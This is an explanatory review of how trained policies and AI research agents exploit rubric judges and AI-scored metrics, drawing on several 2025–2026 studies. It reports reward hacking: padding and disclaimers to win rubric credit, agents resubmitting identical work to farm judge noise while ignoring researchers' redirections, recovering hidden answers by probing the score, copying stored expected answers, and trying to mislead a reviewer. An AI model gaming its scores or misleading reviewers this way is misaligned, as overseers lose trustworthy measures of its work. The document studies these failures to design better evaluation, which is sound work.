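To measure false credit, they checked the policy every 25 training steps on 300 test questions per field. For question $i$ and criterion $k$, let $N_{i,k} = 1$ if the training judge gives credit now but did not at the previous check, and let $J_{i,k} = 1$ if all three panel members reject the criterion. Both are otherwise 0. The exploitation rate is

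$$\text{ExploitationRate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 of those points, the rate is 40 percent.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. By the end, most of the policy's apparent gains were false credit. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39 percent in medicine and rose by about 25 points. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

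The rate can rise because false credit becomes more common or because real improvements run out. Real improvements ran out in the medical run with the weak judge, where the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then stopped rising, while the training judge's score kept going up. The self-internalization gap, a signal that the researchers computed from the policy's own probabilities, changed direction at about the same time.

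Despite the false credit, this policy still outperformed the untrained model. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4 percent to 29.3 percent at step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 percent and stayed close to that.

The panel makes mistakes too. On answers that medical and science experts had graded, its members scored 79 to 81 on a 100-point measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so when it disagrees with the panel, there is little reason to assume the panel is right. Some of the 15 to 28 percent of "false" credit under the strong judge may therefore have been deserved. This concern is weaker for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

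#### Three kinds of misapplied criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort all 53,447 cases of false credit. In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the answer supplied only some of them. An answer might list three treatments when the criterion also required an explanation of each. In 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer only implied, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the other 29 percent, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

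Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. They had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required from 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0 percent of the answers it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8 percent of those it had.

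In one example, a patient asks how often he needs checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to include a question about where he lives. The answer has no such question, only a statement that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

A stronger judge greatly reduces false credit, but it can't penalize a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it judged the same answers without them.

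The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, without using rubrics. The last column gives the changes on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
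| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the mix of criteria is responsible. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors and unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

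During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for criteria about faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. A policy can add a disclaimer to any medical answer with a stock sentence. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The longer answers contained more false claims, apparently because the policy wrote much more rather than because it became less reliable. As its answers to a given question met more presence criteria, the number of claims and the number of incorrect claims both rose, but the proportion that were incorrect barely changed. The added errors still matter, because extra correct instructions don't help a patient who acts on a wrong one.

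This result has several limits. The judges are all language models and may share preferences. When judging without rubrics, they were also told to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which favors the untrained model. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The explanation is also only correlational, since they did not retrain the policy with a different mix of criteria. They consider the smaller effects on HealthBench consistent with its rubrics, in which criteria about faults carry 22.5 percent of the weight. But those rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in the ratings without rubrics, because neither the policy's training nor those ratings used them. That smaller drop probably comes from the questions.

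### Is the weighted sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but offers a different explanation, which its experiments test more directly. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each question, the kind of score that training optimizes. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

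The researchers blame the weighted sum, because points from easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one, as in the nosebleed example. They detected this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

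Their remedy is to sort the criteria into a few groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$, or avoids the fault it describes, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$. In the nosebleed example, the two criteria about pinching and the one against wrong advice could form a group worth 12 points. The criterion about getting medical help would be worth 4, and the three extras together would be worth 6. The short answer then scores 16 out of 22, or 0.73, and the padded one scores 10 out of 22, or 0.45.

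Grouping also changes which criterion the policy gains most from improving on. Suppose a group has two easy criteria that the policy meets 90 percent of the time and a hard one that it meets 20 percent of the time, each independently of the others. Raising the rate on the hard criterion by one percentage point raises the chance of credit for the group by 0.81 points, while the same increase on an easy criterion raises it by only 0.18 points.

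The researchers compared several ways of turning the medical rubrics into a reward, with three runs each:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score after reading the rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups, rewritten and with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
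| Everything in a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and shorter answers recovered almost none. The single overall score did at least as well as grouping. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' earlier experiments, where the best variant also had the judge read the whole rubric and then give one score.

So the weighted sum explains only part of the loss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the rest to the sum across groups, where points can still compensate for one another. But even with everything in a single group, which rules out such compensation, appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. Missing criteria plausibly explain the remaining loss, because no way of combining verdicts can penalize a fault that isn't in the rubric.

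Answers can become more complete without becoming less appropriate. Training the model to imitate sample answers from the same dataset, without any rubric reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about 35.

The effect also varied by field: the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The paper doesn't settle why writing improved, but one possible explanation is that writing policies work new material into the text instead of appending it.

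### Criteria against faults

Researchers have tried to fix rubrics that cover too few faults by adding criteria against them, with modest results so far. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all such "pitfall" criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suspect that the criteria were not specific enough, since a language model had written them in advance and would have had to predict the policy's mistakes.

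The failure clauses in the table above serve a similar purpose. Each names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids a whole group, so the policy can't make up for the fault elsewhere in that group. Adding the clauses raised appropriateness by 2.3 points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

Another option is to add the same general requirements to every rubric. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, this lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4 to 44.4 percent but raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.0 to 30.3 percent. The requirements may have discouraged padding.

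Broad criteria such as "contains no incorrect statements" also require the judge to have accurate knowledge of the subject, and they are hard for the policy to meet. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the share of correctness criteria the policy met rose only from 36.2 to 39.1 percent.

### Rubrics that change during training

Researchers can also wait to see which faults the policy develops and then write criteria against them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* shows why this is needed with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. It gives full marks both to an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid and to one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

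At each training step, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. This usually adds about eight criteria, and the judge then scores the answers with the longer rubric.

The paper gives a mathematical reason for doing this. Assume that true quality is itself a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the training update that true quality would produce and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the one that the rubric produces. Then

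$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\| \le C \sum_{k\,\text{missing}} |w_k|$$

where $C$ depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit on the error. But the result assumes that the new criteria really are part of quality, and a language model that invents criteria can get that wrong.

The method raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4 percent with fixed human-written rubrics to 54.0 or 55.0, depending on which earlier version supplied the comparison answers. The length-controlled win rate rose less than half as much, from 28.0 percent to 31.5 or 30.4, but this time the trained model still beat the untrained one, which scored 28.2. AlpacaEval's judge doesn't use a rubric, so this is some evidence that the new criteria improved more than just the rubric score.

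*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used changing rubrics to train a model that searches the web and writes long research reports. Before training, a language model writes criteria for each question based on search results. During training, the language model reads the latest reports from the model being trained and adds criteria for new strengths and faults. For example, if the model being trained starts copying passages word for word, which makes its citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalize the copying. To limit computation, the method keeps only the added criteria on which the reports differ most.

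Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Most of the gain did not depend on changing the rubrics. Leaving out the new criteria lowered scores by at most about 2 points, though the gap was widening as training went on. The benchmarks also use rubrics for grading, so they may miss the kind of damage Mahmoud and colleagues found.

Fan and Yoon revise the wording and weights of existing criteria instead of adding new ones. For example, a revision might replace "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". They accept a revision only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel and keeps the original meaning. The judge must also separately check whether the required content is present and whether it is supported, and only its lowest rating counts.

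With three small models, this method improved accuracy on the hardest HealthBench questions by 2.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. Freezing the rubric lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for the one model tested. But for that model, a variant of GRPO that didn't adapt the rubric reached 13.3 percent, slightly more than the full method's 13.0. Each result comes from a single run, so the benefit of revising the rubric is uncertain.

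Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh model on the final, revised rubric from the start. It reached 9.0 percent, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. If this holds up in further runs, the revised criteria were useful mainly for correcting the faults the policy had at the time, and were not a better description of a good answer.

*Rubric Dropout* takes a simpler approach and leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step. Whenever a rubric changes, as with Ana's criteria, scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so a researcher needs a fixed reference score to see whether the policy is improving.

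## AI research agents that optimize a judged score

During training, a policy adjusts to the scores it receives without any information about where they came from. A research agent can also read a description of its metric, review every score it has received, and run experiments to find out how the scoring works.

In a typical session, researchers give several agents a task and tell them which metric will score their work. Each agent tries ideas and submits a result. A program or an AI judge scores it and posts the score on a leaderboard that all the agents can see, and each agent then decides what to try next. The agents improve their scores by revising their plans, notes and files, while the underlying models stay the same. They make hundreds of submissions, and nobody has time to read them closely.

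The sessions described here mostly come from alignment research, the study of how to make AI models act as people intend. Several organizations hope agents can speed up this research.

### Arcadia Impact's three runs

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (August 2026) describes three automated alignment runs at Arcadia Impact, an alignment research organization. In a standard run, four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and make a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. The agents can read and comment on one another's submissions. Arcadia's metric is a proxy score and gives no independent check, because the agents see every score and can act on it. Arcadia calls the metric "held-out" because the agents cannot see the data behind it.

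Arcadia's researchers found it hard to tell from the logs how a run had gone. The best tool they have found so far is the check-in. Partway through a run, they copy an agent's conversation and ask the copy what its current goal is, in its own words, and whether it would behave differently if there were no other agents, no leaderboard and no single winner. A judge model then compares the stated goal and the agent's behavior with what the researcher wanted, and gives a goal-alignment score from 0 (the agent is pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (it is pursuing the intended outcome itself). Researchers can also run check-ins on saved conversations after a run has ended.

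An agent can lie in a check-in, as Arcadia points out. The second question is also leading, since an agent asked about the competition may blame it for something the agent would have done anyway. Still, the researchers can compare what an agent says with what it submitted.

#### Teaching a model made-up concepts

In the first run, the agents looked for ways to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts. A bundle might combine red, a dog and a triangle. After learning that bundle, the model could supply the triangle when given the other two. The score was the model's accuracy on hidden examples, provided the model stayed coherent. The best score rose steadily. The human researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

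At three points in the check-ins where goal-alignment scores dropped, the researchers found an agent doing something they had not wanted. One had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public practice metric as uninformative and was optimizing the leaderboard score directly. A third had concluded that the differences among its best results were mostly noise, and made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings. It explained that "the finalist takes my maximum", and that without the competition it would have stopped much earlier.

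Copying a better method is normal in research, and sharing submissions encouraged it. The near-duplicates are harder to defend because the agent said it was collecting lucky draws. Arcadia does not think any of this lowered the run's overall quality, but its researcher had missed this behavior. The post suggests this happened because someone who already has an idea of how a run went will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

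This metric was an accuracy score, so even without an AI judge, agents can exploit random variation in a score when only their best result counts.

#### A metric with no room to climb

In the second run, the agents had to make a change to a model that would survive further training and would not make the model less capable. The metric was far too easy, and the agents reached the maximum score almost at once. They then built harder tests and used them to improve their methods. Arcadia judged the final result correct and useful, and calls this by far its most successful run.

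The researchers were surprised, so they repeated the experiment with one fewer agent. The new group also concluded that the metric had no room left for improvement, built harder tests, and tried much the same strategies.

In Arcadia's interpretation, the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they could not raise the score. That may be right, but nobody ran the same task with a score the agents could raise. The task also made it easy to devise a stricter test, since the agents only had to train the model further or in a more damaging way and check what survived. An agent writing an essay has no such obvious way to test the essay's quality more strictly.

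Even in this run, the researchers had to confirm that the work was sound, and the agents' own descriptions were little help. Arcadia finds that the language always drifts over a long run until outsiders can no longer follow it. Late in this run, for example, one agent wrote that its submission "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

#### A blog post and an AI judge

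The third task was the most open-ended, and Arcadia did not expect it to go well. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude has opinions about AI safety and that safety researchers pick up these opinions from talking to it. An AI judge scored the post on several qualities. The researchers hoped the agents would keep adding evidence and improving the argument.

After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. Most edits changed only the wording or sentence order. The agents had worked out almost immediately how the judging worked and how noisy it was. One noted that the same content had scored 5.75 and 3.0 in a debate that was part of the evaluation. All the agents ended up resubmitting the same text repeatedly in the hope of a lucky score, and one called the process a "lottery" after a poor result. Resubmitting like this can raise the best score for hours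 while the text stays the same.

The researchers tried to stop this in three ways:

- They left comments asking the agents to try new things. The agents made a slightly larger change to the wording, saw no gain and went back to resubmitting.
- They changed the weights in the score. The agents worked out that half of it now depended on the debate, ran practice debates on other models, concluded that the results were noisy and went back to resubmitting.
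- They supplied a version of the post that the human researcher had been writing separately, as a new starting point. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored badly and dropped it.

Arcadia describes the agents as ignoring its instructions, but adds that the instructions conflicted. The original prompt told the agents to maximize the score. A few messages during the run asked for better research, which was what the researchers wanted, but the agents kept following the original prompt.

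The first run lasted six hours and used Claude Fable 5. Arcadia repeated the experiment for 16 hours with Claude Opus 4.8, a different number of agents and no interventions. The agents again exploited random variation in the judge's scores. One called an identical resubmission "a near-zero-downside probe", which was correct under the rules because another submission could raise its best score but never lower it.

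The two attempts also arrived at the same main evidence, though nobody had suggested it to the agents. In both, agents examined Inspect, an open framework for testing AI models, and found that one of its test suites had a Claude model written into the code. They then calculated what share of the recorded changes to Inspect came from Claude.

The human researcher dismissed the second attempt entirely, but the check-ins recorded some real work. One agent, restarted without its earlier conversation, stopped resubmitting rivals' posts and collected data from the Alignment Forum, a site where safety researchers publish. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to chasing the score. Other agents stopped defending their positions for a while and used outside models to test the post's claims.

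#### Other explanations for the third run

These runs don't provide enough evidence to conclude that agents do good research unless an AI judge scores it. Arcadia reports three tasks and a handful of runs, and the tasks differ in much more than how the work was scored.

The brief for the blog post was also unusual, because Arcadia had fixed the conclusion in advance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* suggests in a footnote that the agents may have taken the one-sided assignment as a sign that misrepresenting results was acceptable. The second attempt had the same brief, so it can't rule this out, but it shows that the resubmitting did not depend on one particular model or on the researchers' interventions.

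The goal-alignment scores also come from an AI judge. Arcadia does not report how well they match human ratings, so it is hard to know what a drop of 20 points means. The scores are more useful for deciding which parts of a run to inspect. After a low score, anyone can check without a judge whether the next ten submissions were copies.

Nobody measured the blog post's quality with a reference score either, so the run can't show whether quality fell under optimization. It does show that the agents largely gave up on improving the post, probably because the scores were noisy, trying again had almost no downside, and only the best score counted.

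### Weak-to-strong supervision

In an Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A program could calculate the agents' score from known answers.

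The metric is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let $a_{\text{weak}}$ be the weak model's accuracy, $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ the accuracy that the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels, and $a$ its accuracy with the new method. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

If the weak model gets 60 percent of the answers right and the ceiling is 80 percent, a method that reaches 75 percent has a PGR of 0.75.

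The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. They did best when each began with a different, loosely worded research direction. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas, but they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had.

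#### Hacks that nobody predicted

The agents also raised the PGR in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model choose it every time. On a task that asked whether a piece of code worked, agents ran the code and read the result. Others trained a model from many random starting points, kept the version that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.

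In one hack, agents used the score to work out the hidden answers. They submitted their predictions, changed one and submitted again. If the score (PGR) went up, the new answer was correct. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten in hundreds of hours. With a more practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same hacks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, notes that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

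#### How far the methods carried over

The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were partly optimizing for the test set that produced the 0.97 score. The tests on new data are better evidence. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline for coding. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made the coding results worse.

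Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted it poorly, and they tried only one simple version. But they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

Even a metric that a program computes from correct answers can diverge from the goal. A PGR of 0.97 meant the agents had nearly solved the problem for one pair of small models on one dataset. Anthropic wanted a method that would also work on other models and datasets, and the PGR could not measure that. Anthropic says it chose this problem because success has a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

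### Ten failures and several benchmarks each

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a follow-up that dealt with several of these weaknesses. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open models, one kind at a time. These included deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score.

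For each failure, the agents optimized three to five public benchmarks at once. On each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ numbers. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of only 0.43. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its score is zero. The agents therefore couldn't make up for a neglected benchmark by doing very well on the others, as a policy can with a weighted rubric.

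The researchers kept another benchmark hidden and never gave the agents a score on it. They also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behavior and another rates the resulting conversations.

The best methods closed 26 percent of the gap for flattery and 96 percent for reward hacking, with the other failures in between. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests beat the untrained model in almost all the Petri audits, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize, which suggests that the variety of benchmarks mattered.

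The agents also beat 28 human safety researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human proposal. But the humans could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' reported result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the best attempt biases the agents' result upward, and they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

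#### Cheating and side effects

An AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of them, an agent had rerun the same model hoping for a better score. One of these agents reasoned, much like the agents at Arcadia, "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved methods. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

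Noise farming was thus rare here and did little damage, but it dominated Arcadia's third run. The rules probably explain part of the difference. Each attempt required a written method, approval of its code and half an hour of training, so a rerun took much more work than resubmitting a blog post. The agents also had real improvements to find.

The check for side effects was weaker. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly lowered a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But with only 200 or 300 questions per test, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count as clear. On instruction following, the reported method scored lower than the untrained model for all ten failures, and lost between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

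None of these drops is statistically significant on its own. But if the methods had no effect, the probability of seeing drops in all ten comparisons would be about one in a thousand, or somewhat higher because some of the comparisons share a baseline. The agents' methods probably did improve behavior while making instruction following worse, and the score did not penalize that loss as long as it stayed below the threshold.

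In a last experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. They closed 65 percent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Anthropic presents this as an early positive sign. But the agents were optimizing the Petri score itself, which the main experiments had used as an independent test, so the 65 percent is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results.

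### Numbers, experiments and arguments

In April 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people evaluate it, a distinction that helps explain why these projects went so differently. In "number go up" domains, a clear quantitative metric shows whether the work has improved. He mentions weak-to-strong generalization as a part of alignment research that people can treat this way.

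Normal science, such as biology or physics, raises vaguer questions: whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of answering them, because new experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof can expose mistakes. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, has neither of these checks, so people rely on thinking and arguing, and often never find out who was right.

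Anthropic's two studies gave alignment problems a numerical score to improve. Arcadia's blog post was an argument about how Claude influences a community, which is much closer to conceptual research, and its score was an AI judge's opinion. By Carlsmith's account, the post was already hard to evaluate, and using an AI judge made that problem look solved.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research. He also thinks agents doing this work could run many experiments on evaluation methods, which would make conceptual research easier to evaluate later.

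#### Work that people judge badly

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They call a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment about them is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think this is the case for two important parts of alignment research: deciding what a test result implies about a model's real behavior, and combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk.

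They argue that optimization makes errors in such work harder to find. Suppose a set of research reports has 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90 of the obvious errors but only 10 of the subtle ones. Of the 100 errors that remain, 90 are subtle. A model trained on the reviewer's approval learns to produce reports that she approves of, including reports whose errors she misses. AI-written research may also contain mistakes that no human would make, and there may be too much of it to read carefully.

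Combining the evidence is also a problem, because studies by copies of one model may share the same flaw. If ten studies each have an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, but it rises to one in ten if they all rest on a single assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false. In most fields, later experiments would expose the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment it might be discovered only after a developer had released a dangerous system.

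Chen and colleagues reply that their own project is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. This is a good answer for single methods, because an agent can't raise its benchmark score by writing a persuasive description of a method that fails.

But the results still depend on fallible judgment in other ways. People chose the benchmarks and decided how much capability loss to accept. An AI judge grades the answers in some of the benchmarks, and Petri uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to run the conversations and to rate them. Deciding what the results imply about a model in use is the kind of task Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. Chen and colleagues concede that their findings may not extend to open-ended research, so the two papers disagree less than the reply suggests.

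Others question how often the errors would lead to false confidence. In the comments on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary of the paper on LessWrong, one reader expects people to know that AI-written research is unreliable and discount it. The main harm would then be wasted work, with millions of papers persuading people no more than thousands would. Another reader, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thinks people can supervise more than the paper claims, because engineers can measure whether their tests have covered the situations that matter.

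Arcadia's experience gives some support to both the paper and the first reader. Its researcher trusted the first run too much and dismissed the second attempt at the blog post too completely.

### When the optimizer works on the judge

Bowkis and colleagues also warn about agents that design their own metrics, because a hidden flaw in a metric spreads to all the work that optimizes it. The harder tests in Arcadia's second run worked well, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what can go wrong. This field report covers several months of running loops in which one model rewrites another's instructions to raise a score, mostly for contract review and legal compliance checks.

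One early loop was meant to improve a judge that rated software quality from 1 to 5. The optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions and kept whichever version came closest to human experts' ratings. The judge's average error was 0.96 points at the start and fell to 0.92 after the optimizer replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder.

With no rubric, the judge wrote prose that contained no ratings. The code that collected the ratings found none and entered a 3 for everything without reporting an error. The original judge had given scattered 4s and 5s, which were often too generous. For example, if experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 4, its average error is 1.25. Rating every program 3 reduces the average error to 0.5, though it doesn't distinguish better programs from worse ones. The loop selected the empty rubric, and a person found the problem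 only by inspecting it.

In another loop, the score depended partly on whether an AI judge accepted the agent's explanation of a faulty clause. The optimizer found that the judge favored certain terms and told the agent to open every explanation with a fixed paragraph full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses.

The reference answers can be wrong too. A bug in the software that imported human reviews had marked some illegal clauses as acceptable. When the agent correctly objected that an agreement lacked required tax clauses, the judge counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the rules about tax from the agent's instructions, which made the agent worse.

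Agents with access to files cheated more directly. They found stored results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers, which gave them a perfect score on 47 contract cases. Without file access, the same system passed 68.1 percent of them. Wahi discovered the copying because one of the cases happened to have an expected answer that no honest reviewer would give.

#### Six attempts to repair a judge

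Wahi first tried to improve the software judge's instructions. He tested each version on 54 code repositories and counted how often the judge's rating exactly matched the reference rating.

| Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
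| Step-by-step checks before rating | 24 | 0.65 |
| Maximum scores for a fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| Explanation first, rating last | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last change helped noticeably, and it did not change the rubric's wording. Wahi argues that when the judge had to give its rating first, it then wrote an explanation to justify that rating.

The idea is plausible, but Wahi has little data to support it. In a single run, the final version matched the reference ratings on three more repositories than the original did. Senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to imitate them produced the reference ratings for the other 39. Wahi had also adjusted the judge on a set of 15 repositories, where it matched the human ratings 80 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent on all 54.

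## Testing a metric before a run

A researcher can find some of these faults before a run starts. Arcadia's agents worked out almost at once how noisy the blog post's judge was, and the researchers could have learned this by having the judge score one draft ten times. Ana can make five kinds of checks before anything optimizes her judge's score. She should start by ranking some drafts herself before she sees the judge's scores, which would influence her.

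### Ranking outputs blind

Ana takes ten drafts of the report on school hours, ranks them from best to worst, and only then looks at the judge's scores. If the draft she ranked last scored near the top, she rereads it, because either the judge is wrong or she ranked by a criterion she never wrote down. She repeats this with other requests, comparing only drafts written for the same request.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why the drafts should answer the same request. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with stored reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

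Landesberg measured what this meant for best-of-4 with a quantity called recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

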